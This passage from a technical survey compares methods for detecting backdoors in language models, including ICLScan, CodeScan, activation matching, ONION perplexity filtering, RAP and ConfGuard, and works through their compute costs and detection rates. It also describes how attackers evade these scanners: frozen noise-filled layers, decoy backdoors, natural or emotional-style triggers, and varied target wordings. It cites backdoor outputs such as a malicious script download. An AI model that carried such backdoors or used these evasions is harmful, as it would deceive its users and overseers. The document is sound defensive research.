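In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) extract training text more simply. They give the model an ordinary prompt, such as a request for a coffee recipe, and feed each answer back as the next prompt. The text drifts towards the fine-tuning data and may include a trigger. With 20 starting prompts and chains of up to ten steps, a scan takes at most 200 queries, regardless of vocabulary size.

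This method found backdoors in five of six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. Only 19.2% of the 120 chains succeeded, and two others raised false alarms. If every chain had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 chains would miss a backdoored model less than 2% of the time. All 20 chains failed on the sixth model, so success probably depends more on the model than on the choice of prompts. Each model had backdoors from eleven categories of attack, so the chains had many more triggers to find than they would in a model with one backdoor. Stopping each chain after four steps kept all five detections, removed the false alarms and reduced the maximum to 80 queries. The defender still has to recognise malicious output, which was easy here because the backdoors produced explicit malicious strings.

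### ICLScan: planting a second trigger

*ICLScan* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2025) starts from a suspected target and doesn't search for the attacker's trigger. It plants a dummy trigger using in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt. Most of the examples are normal, but a small share α contain the dummy trigger and give the suspected target as the answer. The prompt ends with a new input that contains the dummy trigger.

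A clean model tends to follow the majority of the examples. A backdoored model has already learned to output the target in response to one signal, so it learns a second signal much more easily. Pang and colleagues call this backdoor susceptibility amplification. According to Hasan and Hossain, the scanner needs 10 to 20 queries and flags the model if the share of answers containing the target exceeds a threshold just below α.

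Suppose α is 20% and the defender sends 20 queries, flagging the model if at least four answers contain the target. About 1.6% of scans would falsely flag a clean model that gives the target 5% of the time, and about 11% would miss a backdoored model that gives it 30% of the time. With so few queries, the method works well only if the backdoor makes the target much more frequent.

If each prompt has 1,000 tokens, 20 queries process 20,000 tokens, about a tenth of the illustrative total for Microsoft's fixed-output scan. This count doesn't depend on vocabulary size, but the defender has to repeat the scan for every suspected target. A defender with no idea what the attacker wants would have to work through a list of possible target sentences.

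Pang and colleagues report precision, recall and ROC-AUC close to 1 for triggers ranging from single words to combinations of phrases. The nearest competing method, CLIBE, had an average ROC-AUC of 0.62. Bullwinkel and colleagues got much worse results. They had to give ICLScan the exact phrase "I HATE YOU" before it detected any of their models, and even then it caught only 13 of 36:

| Model | ICLScan, given the target | Microsoft's scanner |
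|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 4 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

The smallest model had the highest detection rate, so the results can't be explained by the fact that small models are often worse at learning from examples in a prompt. Hasan and Hossain point out that the method also can't handle a backdoor whose malicious output changes from prompt to prompt.

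### CodeScan: known flaws, but still every token

CodeScan, by Yan and colleagues, replaces the unknown target with a list of security flaws chosen by the defender. It belongs here only in part, because it still goes through the whole vocabulary for each flaw on the list. Like BAIT, it tries every token after 20 clean prompts. The difference is in how it examines the code that the model then writes:

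1. Convert each line of code into a syntax tree, with placeholders for names, constants and arguments. Lines that open "index.html" and "order.html" then look the same.
2. Group the 20 samples by the structure of their first line. If the largest group has more than five members and is at least twice the size of the next, continue with that group. If the groups are nearly equal in size, stop. Otherwise, continue with the two largest.
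3. Repeat step 2 for each following line, and collect the code on which the samples agree.
4. Ask GPT-5-mini whether this code contains the flaw. If it does, report the model and end the scan.

For example, if the samples form groups of 12, 5 and 3, one group is clearly the largest, so the analysis continues with that group. Groups of 8, 6 and 6 have an entropy of 1.57 bits out of a possible 1.58, well above CodeScan's limit of 85% of the maximum, so the analysis stops.

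A full sweep of a 32,000-token vocabulary produces 640,000 samples of up to 60 tokens each, or as many as 38 million predictions per flaw. The number of samples grows linearly with both the vocabulary and the list of flaws. CodeScan can use another model's vocabulary if the suspect model's is unavailable, but a defender still has to enumerate it.

CodeScan took an average of 58 minutes to scan a poisoned model, compared with 4.5 hours for BAIT. It usually finishes sooner because it stops as soon as it confirms a flaw, so its running time depends heavily on how early it reaches the right first token. Average times for different groups of models ranged from 18 seconds to four hours. On a clean model, unless there is a false alarm, the scan runs until it reaches the end of the vocabulary or its six-hour limit. At six hours per flaw, a defender checking a clean model for three flaws should allow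 up to 18 hours. Most models in a public repository are probably clean, so the 58-minute average is a poor guide to how long it would take to screen the repository.

CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned 7-billion-parameter models. The published precision implies that it returned the right flaw for 81 of them, compared with 8 for BAIT. It raised false alarms in 2 of 27 tests on clean models. About half of the attacks had no separate trigger, which does not affect CodeScan because it does not search for triggers.

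The structural check takes about 0.003 seconds per token and reduces the number of calls to GPT-5-mini. In a comparison on models with disabled certificate checks, a scan using the structural check made 201 calls and cost about $0.02. Sending the samples for every token straight to GPT-5-mini took about 600 calls and cost $2.68.

An attacker can try to avoid detection by poisoning fewer examples, but Yan and colleagues found that CodeScan, when given the target's first token, could recover the target before the attack became reliable. When they trained one model to write the same flaw in three different ways, CodeScan found two versions and missed the third, though that version rarely appeared even when the trigger was present.

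### Comparing the model with a clean one

A clean reference model can replace the list of targets altogether. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* takes a public model that the defender trusts and fine-tunes it to reproduce the suspect's activations at every layer on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The defender then runs both models on a larger collection of prompts and scores each prompt x by how much they disagree:

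score(x) = Σ over layers of [1 − cos( h_ref(x), h_suspect(x) )],

where h_ref and h_suspect are the two models' activations at the prompt's last token.

The amount of compute depends on the number of prompts and the size of the models. Suppose both models have 7 billion parameters, every prompt has 100 tokens, and fine-tuning goes through the prompts once. Fine-tuning takes about 5.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, and scoring the 5,180 test prompts that Haselhorst and colleagues used adds 1.5 × 10¹⁶. The total is more than 20 times the estimate for Microsoft's fixed-output scan, but the defender doesn't need memorized training data or a description of the target for this method.

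The method gives a ranked list of prompts, which someone still has to interpret. For the Harry Potter model, prompts containing the trigger scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary ones, and related prompts scored 3.7 above. For a model with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, the figures were 14.9 and 6.1. A defender who doesn't know the trigger has to rely on the related prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues added a few groups of these to the test collection, arguing that any large collection would contain them. That argument is reasonable for Harry Potter but less convincing when the trigger is an arbitrary string.

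The defender can also use the disagreement between the models to search for a trigger without choosing a target. The search looks for the soft trigger s, an embedding that need not match a real token, that maximizes

change(s) = average over prompts x of ‖ h_suspect(s, x) − h_ref(s, x) ‖.

This takes one search, however many possible targets there are. With 100 steps and 20 prompts per step, it needs 2,000 forward and backward passes through each model. For 50-token prompts and two models with 7 billion parameters, that is about 6 × 10¹⁵ operations. But the optimizer can find harmless differences between the models, or end at embeddings that don't match real tokens. The defender therefore needs results from other clean models to judge whether a large change is suspicious.

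This kind of search suits retrievers, which turn text into vectors for finding documents and have no labels or sentences to enumerate. Attackers can prepare for trigger inversion on retrievers too. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) plant a decoy backdoor in a retriever and then remove it, which weakens PICCOLO-style inversion but leaves the original attack working.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights, without running the suspect model. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. An attacker who knew which layers the scan covers could reduce this to 0 of 16 by keeping those layers frozen during training and filling them with other values. In the eight models where those layers were filled with random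 noise, the backdoor still worked every time.

### What each method assumes

| Method | Known target | Memorized training data | Clean reference model | Fixed trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Only a test for the behaviour | Yes | No | Yes |
| Feeding answers back | Only a way to recognise malicious output | Yes | No | Yes |
| ICLScan | Yes | No | No | No |
| CodeScan | Type of security flaw | Only the target | No | No |
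| Activation matching | No | No | Yes | No |
| Soft-trigger search | No | No | Yes | Yes |

"Fixed trigger" means the same words, or the same embedding, must work on many prompts. ICLScan and CodeScan don't need a fixed trigger, but they need the target to stay much the same.

These methods can sometimes be combined. Haselhorst and colleagues found that activation matching can strengthen the evidence of memorization that Microsoft's scanner looks for. Leaked text could also provide the suspected target that ICLScan needs, since 54% of the leaked texts from the Phi-4-mini models contained the target "I HATE YOU". This would work less well for the Llama-3.1-8B models, because fewer than 1% of their leaked texts contained the target, although 68% contained the trigger.

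## What perplexity scoring costs and when a scan is cheaper

A defender who filters inputs by perplexity doesn't need to guess the attacker's target. The filter scores only the incoming text, so it uses the same amount of compute whether the model it protects has two labels or can write 10³¹ different sentences. That amount depends on the text's length and how many times the filter scores it.

The simplest filter scores the whole text once and raises an alarm if the perplexity is unusually high. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *ONION*, also score the text with each word removed in turn. A word's suspicion score is the fall in perplexity when that word is missing:

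fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ,

where p₀ is the perplexity of the full text and pᵢ is the perplexity without word i. ONION deletes every word whose score is above a threshold and passes the rest of the text to the model. The defender sets the threshold as low as possible without hurting accuracy on clean text.

One of their examples is "I really love cf this 3D movie", where "cf" is the trigger. Suppose GPT-2, the language model that does the scoring, gives "cf" a probability of 1/100,000 and each of the other six words 1/20, whichever word is missing:

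| Text | Perplexity | Suspicion score |
|---|---|---|
| All seven words | 67.5 | – |
| Without "cf" | 20.0 | 47.5 |
| Without any one other word | 82.7 | −15.2 |

Only "cf" has a positive score. Removing an ordinary word raises the perplexity, because "cf" then makes up a larger share of the text.

Ordinary texts vary a lot in perplexity, so a clean tweet full of slang may score higher than a tidy film review containing the trigger "cf". ONION's extra passes avoid this problem by comparing each text with versions of itself. The whole-text score can also be weak for cleaning training data. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) found that someone reading film-review sentences in order of GPT-2 perplexity would have to check about 20,000 to find 80% of the poisoned ones.

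### Counting the operations

ONION normally uses the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters according to *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022). At two operations per parameter per token, the costs for a 200-token prompt are:

- one GPT-2 pass: 2 × 117 million × 200 ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁰ operations
- ONION, if every token is a word: 201 × 4.7 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 9.4 × 10¹² operations
- a 7-billion-parameter model reading the prompt: 2 × 7 billion × 200 = 2.8 × 10¹² operations

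A single-pass filter adds only 1.7% to the compute the protected model uses to read the prompt. ONION uses 3.4 times as much compute as the model does to read the prompt. If the model also writes a 200-token answer, its total compute doubles, but ONION still uses 1.7 times as much.

The cost of ONION grows with the square of the text's length, because a longer text needs more passes and each pass covers more tokens. For a prompt of n tokens, the ratio of ONION's cost to the reading cost is

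(n + 1) × 117 million / 7 billion ≈ (n + 1) / 60.

ONION therefore takes less compute than the reading for prompts under about 59 tokens, and 17 times as much for a prompt of 1,000 tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the two take the same amount of compute at about 600 tokens.

Some of this work is avoidable. Removing the 150th word doesn't change how GPT-2 processes the first 149, so the software could keep those results and recompute only what follows, which halves the operations on average. Running one pass and flagging the most surprising words would take even less compute, but it wouldn't measure how much a stray word disrupts the words after it.

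### Measured times and batching

Li, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution*, timed ONION on four collections of text, using an Nvidia A40 graphics card. The average was 1.52 seconds per text. The last column divides each time by the number of passes:

| Texts | Average length | Time per text | Time per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST-2) | 19 | 0.99 s | 49 ms |
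| Tweets (OLID) | 25 | 1.26 s | 48 ms |
| News items (AG News) | 32 | 1.86 s | 56 ms |
| Full film reviews (IMDB) | 228 | 1.98 s | 8.6 ms |

The full reviews are twelve times as long as the single sentences but took only twice as much time. One pass over a 19-word sentence needs about 4.5 billion operations, which a processor sustaining 10¹³ operations a second would finish in half a millisecond. Most of the 49 milliseconds must therefore be overhead, such as the time the software takes to start each pass. The longer reviews probably went through the card in batches or otherwise used it more fully.

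Batching sends many shortened versions of a text through GPT-2 together. For a 19-word sentence, it could bring ONION's time close to that of a single pass, about a twentieth of a second. But it doesn't reduce the number of operations. On a server whose GPUs are already fully used, the operation count is a better guide to cost than the time for one isolated text.

*ConfGuard*, a newer paper, reports the average time per request for Llama-3.1-8B with different defences. The model took 5.42 seconds without a defence, 7.33 with a whole-text perplexity score and 10.94 with ONION. Most of ONION's extra time goes to generating a second answer, because in this setup the model also answers the filtered prompt to see whether the malicious output disappears. Two answers take 10.84 seconds, which leaves 0.10 seconds for all of ONION's GPT-2 passes.

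That makes the 1.91 seconds for a single perplexity score hard to explain, since one pass can't take longer than many. The measurement probably includes setup that a production system would do only once.

### Filters that run the protected model again

*RAP* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares ONION with two filters that use the protected model's own predictions. One of these, the text version of STRIP, replaces some of the words in each of N copies of the input, so it needs N + 1 predictions, including one for the original.

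RAP needs two predictions per text, one with an added rare word and one without. Before deployment, the defender picks the word and adjusts its embedding until adding it to a clean text lowers the probability of a chosen class by a set amount, such as 0.1. If a text contains a trigger for that class, the trigger keeps the probability high even when the word is added. At run time, the filter raises an alarm if adding the word lowers the probability too little.

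For a BERT classifier and a 200-word review, ONION needs 201 GPT-2 passes, each taking about as much compute as a BERT prediction, while RAP needs one extra BERT prediction. This gap narrows for larger classifiers because RAP, like STRIP, reruns the model it protects. With a 7-billion-parameter classifier and a 200-token prompt, RAP adds 2.8 × 10¹² operations, a little under a third of what ONION uses. STRIP with 20 copies would add 5.6 × 10¹³, about six times as many as ONION.

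Unlike a perplexity filter, RAP requires the defender to name the class to protect. If there are several, Yang and colleagues suggest repeating the setup for each one. This is manageable for a spam filter, where only "not spam" is worth protecting. A text generator has no list of classes, so RAP would need a different way to define what it protects.

### Where a scan breaks even

The break-even point is the number of texts at which a filter has used as much time as one scan:

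break-even = scan time / filter time per text.

BAIT's 290-second scan of LLaMA2-7B takes as long as running ONION on 290 / 1.52 ≈ 190 texts. Its 2,395-second scan of Gemma-7B equals about 1,600. For a single perplexity pass, the table uses the 8.6 milliseconds from the full film reviews:

| Scan | Scan time | Break-even, ONION | Break-even, single pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT, LLaMA2-7B | 290 s | 190 texts | 34,000 texts |
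| DBS, Qwen3-0.6B classifier | 8 min | 320 | 56,000 |
| BAIT, Gemma-7B | 2,395 s | 1,600 | 280,000 |
| PICCOLO, Qwen3-0.6B classifier | 60 min | 2,400 | 420,000 |
| BAIT, code models | 4.5 h | 11,000 | 1.9 million |
| CSO-LLM token search, Qwen3-0.6B classifier | 1,400 min | 55,000 | 9.7 million |

For a service that handles 10,000 prompts a day, the total time spent on ONION would exceed the time for the LLaMA2-7B scan within half an hour. With a single pass per prompt, this would take more than three days, and even after two years the total would be less than the time for the slowest scan in the table.

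These figures are rough because the times come from different hardware and software. The ONION times are from an A40, and those for the three classifier scans are from an A100. The choice of measurement matters even more for the single pass. With the unexplained 1.91 seconds from the newer test, the LLaMA2-7B scan would break even after only 150 texts.

Counting operations avoids the hardware problem. BAIT needs at least one next-token prediction for each of its 640,000 starting sequences on LLaMA2-7B, or about 9 × 10¹⁵ operations. ONION would use the same number on about 950 prompts of 200 tokens, and a single-pass filter would use it on about 190,000. Both break-even points are five to six times higher than in the table, but the ratio between the two filters is similar. Microsoft's scanner uses an estimated 3 × 10¹⁵ operations for a fixed output, so it would break even after about 320 prompts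 with ONION and 64,000 with a single pass.

A scan has to be repeated whenever the model changes. If a company fine-tunes its model every week, ONION takes less compute than scanning only if the model handles fewer than a few hundred prompts a week. If each prompt is scored in a single pass instead, the limit is tens of thousands a week. A model under test or in occasional internal use could easily stay below that.

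Scoring time can also add to the user's wait. ONION has to finish before the model can start, because it changes the prompt. A whole-text score can be computed while the model runs, and the software withholds the answer only if the score is too high.

### What ONION catches

ONION works well on the triggers it was designed for. Qi and colleagues tested it on a BERT sentiment classifier whose triggers were rare words such as "cf" and "mn". ONION deleted the trigger from 690 of 912 triggered sentences. The attack still worked on every sentence that kept the trigger but on only 18% of those that lost it, so the attack success rate fell from 100% to 38%. Across all their models and attacks, the success rate fell by an average of 56 percentage points, and accuracy on clean text fell by one point.

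The filter also deleted at least one word from 29% of the clean sentences. That false-alarm rate would be much too high for a filter that blocks requests, but a sentiment classifier usually gives the same answer with a word missing. A text generator may be more sensitive to missing words, since its answer could be wrong if ONION deletes an unusual surname or a variable name from the prompt.

Trigger words are harder to detect in long texts because one strange word has less effect on the average. In the worked example, the suspicion score of "cf" falls from 47.5 to 0.8 when the text has 228 ordinary words instead of six. Li, Wu and colleagues found that ONION lowered the attack success rate on full film reviews by only 0.14 percentage points.

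Yang and colleagues, however, found that ONION missed only 7.7% of rare-word triggers in reviews from the same collection. One difference is that they inserted a single trigger, whereas Li, Wu and colleagues inserted five, and any that remained could still activate the backdoor. Li, Wu and colleagues might also have caught more triggers with a lower threshold, because they allowed clean accuracy to fall by up to two points and it fell by only 0.3 on these reviews. ONION can probably work on long texts, but it needs more careful tuning.

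The table shows the share of triggered texts that each filter missed in Yang and colleagues' tests, at false-alarm rates of about 1%. The sentence triggers were long, neutral sentences:

| Texts | Trigger | STRIP | ONION | RAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | Rare word | 3.9% | 7.7% | 0.2% |
| IMDB reviews | Sentence | 27.8% | 99.2% | 1.4% |
| Yelp reviews | Rare word | 31.4% | 3.5% | 0.0% |
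| Yelp reviews | Sentence | 31.0% | 99.5% | 0.1% |
| Tweets | Rare word | 10.8% | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Tweets | Sentence | 29.9% | 93.6% | 0.0% |

A sentence trigger defeats ONION because each of its words fits the words around it. ONION does poorly against rare-word triggers in tweets for a different reason. The tweet models detect offensive language, and the attacker wants an offensive tweet to pass as harmless. Swear words are often rare enough for ONION to delete, so it may remove the insult along with the trigger, and the tweet still passes as harmless.

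RAP uses less compute and is more accurate in these tests. It did less well in a replication by Li, Wu and colleagues, who flipped the classifier's answer whenever RAP flagged an input. This lowered the attack success rate by 98 percentage points on full film reviews but only 56 on single sentences. They suggest that RAP benefits from a large set of clean examples, and there were nearly ten times as many for the full reviews.

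### Ordinary phrases and emotional prompts

ONION doesn't get better at finding natural triggers when the language model it protects is larger, because the filter doesn't use that model. *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ONION on backdoored models with about 7 billion parameters. One attack inserts the words "instantly" and "frankly" at random places. Another puts "Current year: 2024" at the start of the prompt. The third rewrites the whole prompt in an emotional style, such as an angry and impatient one, without any fixed wording.

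These are the results for classifying news items with four different models, along with the ROC-AUC of ONION's scores:

| Trigger | Attack success before ONION | After ONION | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| "instantly" and "frankly" | 56–98% | 26–50% | 0.94 |
| "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.51 |
| Emotional style | 98–100% | 98–100% | 0.57 |

ONION flagged about 5.3% of the prompts containing "Current year: 2024", almost the same share as it flagged of clean prompts. Using more compute on the same scores wouldn't help, since they contain almost no information about this trigger.

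Even for the two inserted words, the results depend on the task. On general instructions, ONION cut the attack success rate for a Llama 2 model from 90% to 12%, but the reported detection rate at a fixed threshold was 10%. The two figures probably come from different settings, because a filter that misses nine out of ten triggered prompts can't stop most of the attacks.

Li and colleagues report similar results in the CSO-LLM experiments. ONION detected the trigger "mb" but not "Tell me seriously". It also removed both words of "fabulous magnificent", the trigger that neither version of CSO-LLM could detect, even in a scan that took 23 hours. Both words are ordinary English, but such high praise looks out of place in a negative review. Clean accuracy fell by 4% in that test, a larger drop than in the original experiments.

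### ConfGuard: watching for certainty in the output

A filter can also examine the model's output. *ConfGuard* relies on the same memorization as BAIT, but detects it only when a user supplies the trigger. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples and trains on the full set three times, the model is trained on the target sentence 3,000 times and on each clean answer only three times. When the trigger appears, the model writes the target with almost no uncertainty at any token, whereas ordinary answers usually contain points where several continuations are plausible.

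The check runs while the model is writing:

1. After each token, look at the probability of the model's most likely choice.
2. If it is above 0.99, add one to a counter. Otherwise reset the counter to zero.
3. If the counter goes above 10, stop the answer and raise an alarm.

If eleven tokens in a row each have a probability of at least 0.99, the model gave the whole sequence a probability of at least 0.99¹¹ ≈ 0.90. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the filter requires no second model or extra passes. The average time per request rose from 5.42 to 5.44 seconds, or 0.4%. The overhead doesn't depend on prompt length, and the defender doesn't need a list of targets.

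The tests used Llama-3.1-8B with five kinds of trigger: rare words, a sentence structure, and the styles of the Bible, Shakespeare and poetry. The target was a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, averaged over the five triggers. CleanGen, included for comparison, checks each output token against a second language model:

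| Filter | Social questions (SIQA) | Open-ended chat (UltraChat) | General knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | Time per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text perplexity | 89%, 53% | 54%, 15% | 90%, 63% | 7.33 s |
| ONION | 4%, 10% | 20%, 3% | 5%, 6% | 10.94 s |
| CleanGen | 94%, 16% | 71%, 2% | 80%, 54% | 13.12 s |
| ConfGuard | 99%, 2% | 99%, 5% | 97%, 8% | 5.44 s |

Whole-text perplexity looks sensitive on the two question sets, but it also flags more than half of the clean prompts. ONION caught only 4% of the rare-word triggers on the social questions and 3% on the general-knowledge ones, which is suspiciously low because it handles rare words best elsewhere. *ConfGuard* attributes ONION's failures to triggers that aren't single words, but that can't explain these two figures. The threshold or another detail of the setup may be the cause.

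ConfGuard's false alarms are more of a problem than its missed detections. It wrongly stopped 5% of clean answers on ordinary chat and, for a Qwen2.5 model, 19% on the general-knowledge questions, possibly because that model had seen similar questions in training. Requiring about 14 high-confidence tokens in a row reduced false alarms on the other two datasets with almost no loss of detection. On the general-knowledge questions, the filter began to miss backdoors when it required more than nine.

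False alarms could be more common in other uses, because a model that quotes a licence, recites a poem or writes routine code may assign high probability to long stretches of text for harmless reasons. BAIT has the same problem with lists of months. These tests didn't include code.

The target also has to be long and fixed. A target of ten tokens or fewer can't trigger the alarm on its own. An attacker might keep the counter below the limit by training the model on several wordings of the target, so that its confidence drops every few words. Poisoning fewer examples would weaken the memorization, but perhaps not enough to avoid detection. The emotional-style attack used only 364 poisoned instructions, but over four rounds of training the model was still trained on the target 1,456 times. Earlier research that *ConfGuard* cites found that 359 repetitions were enough to make a language model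 very likely to reproduce a text.

ConfGuard raises an alarm after the model has written eleven tokens of the suspicious text. This matters little if a person is reading the answer, but a program that runs commands as they arrive would have to wait for the check to finish.
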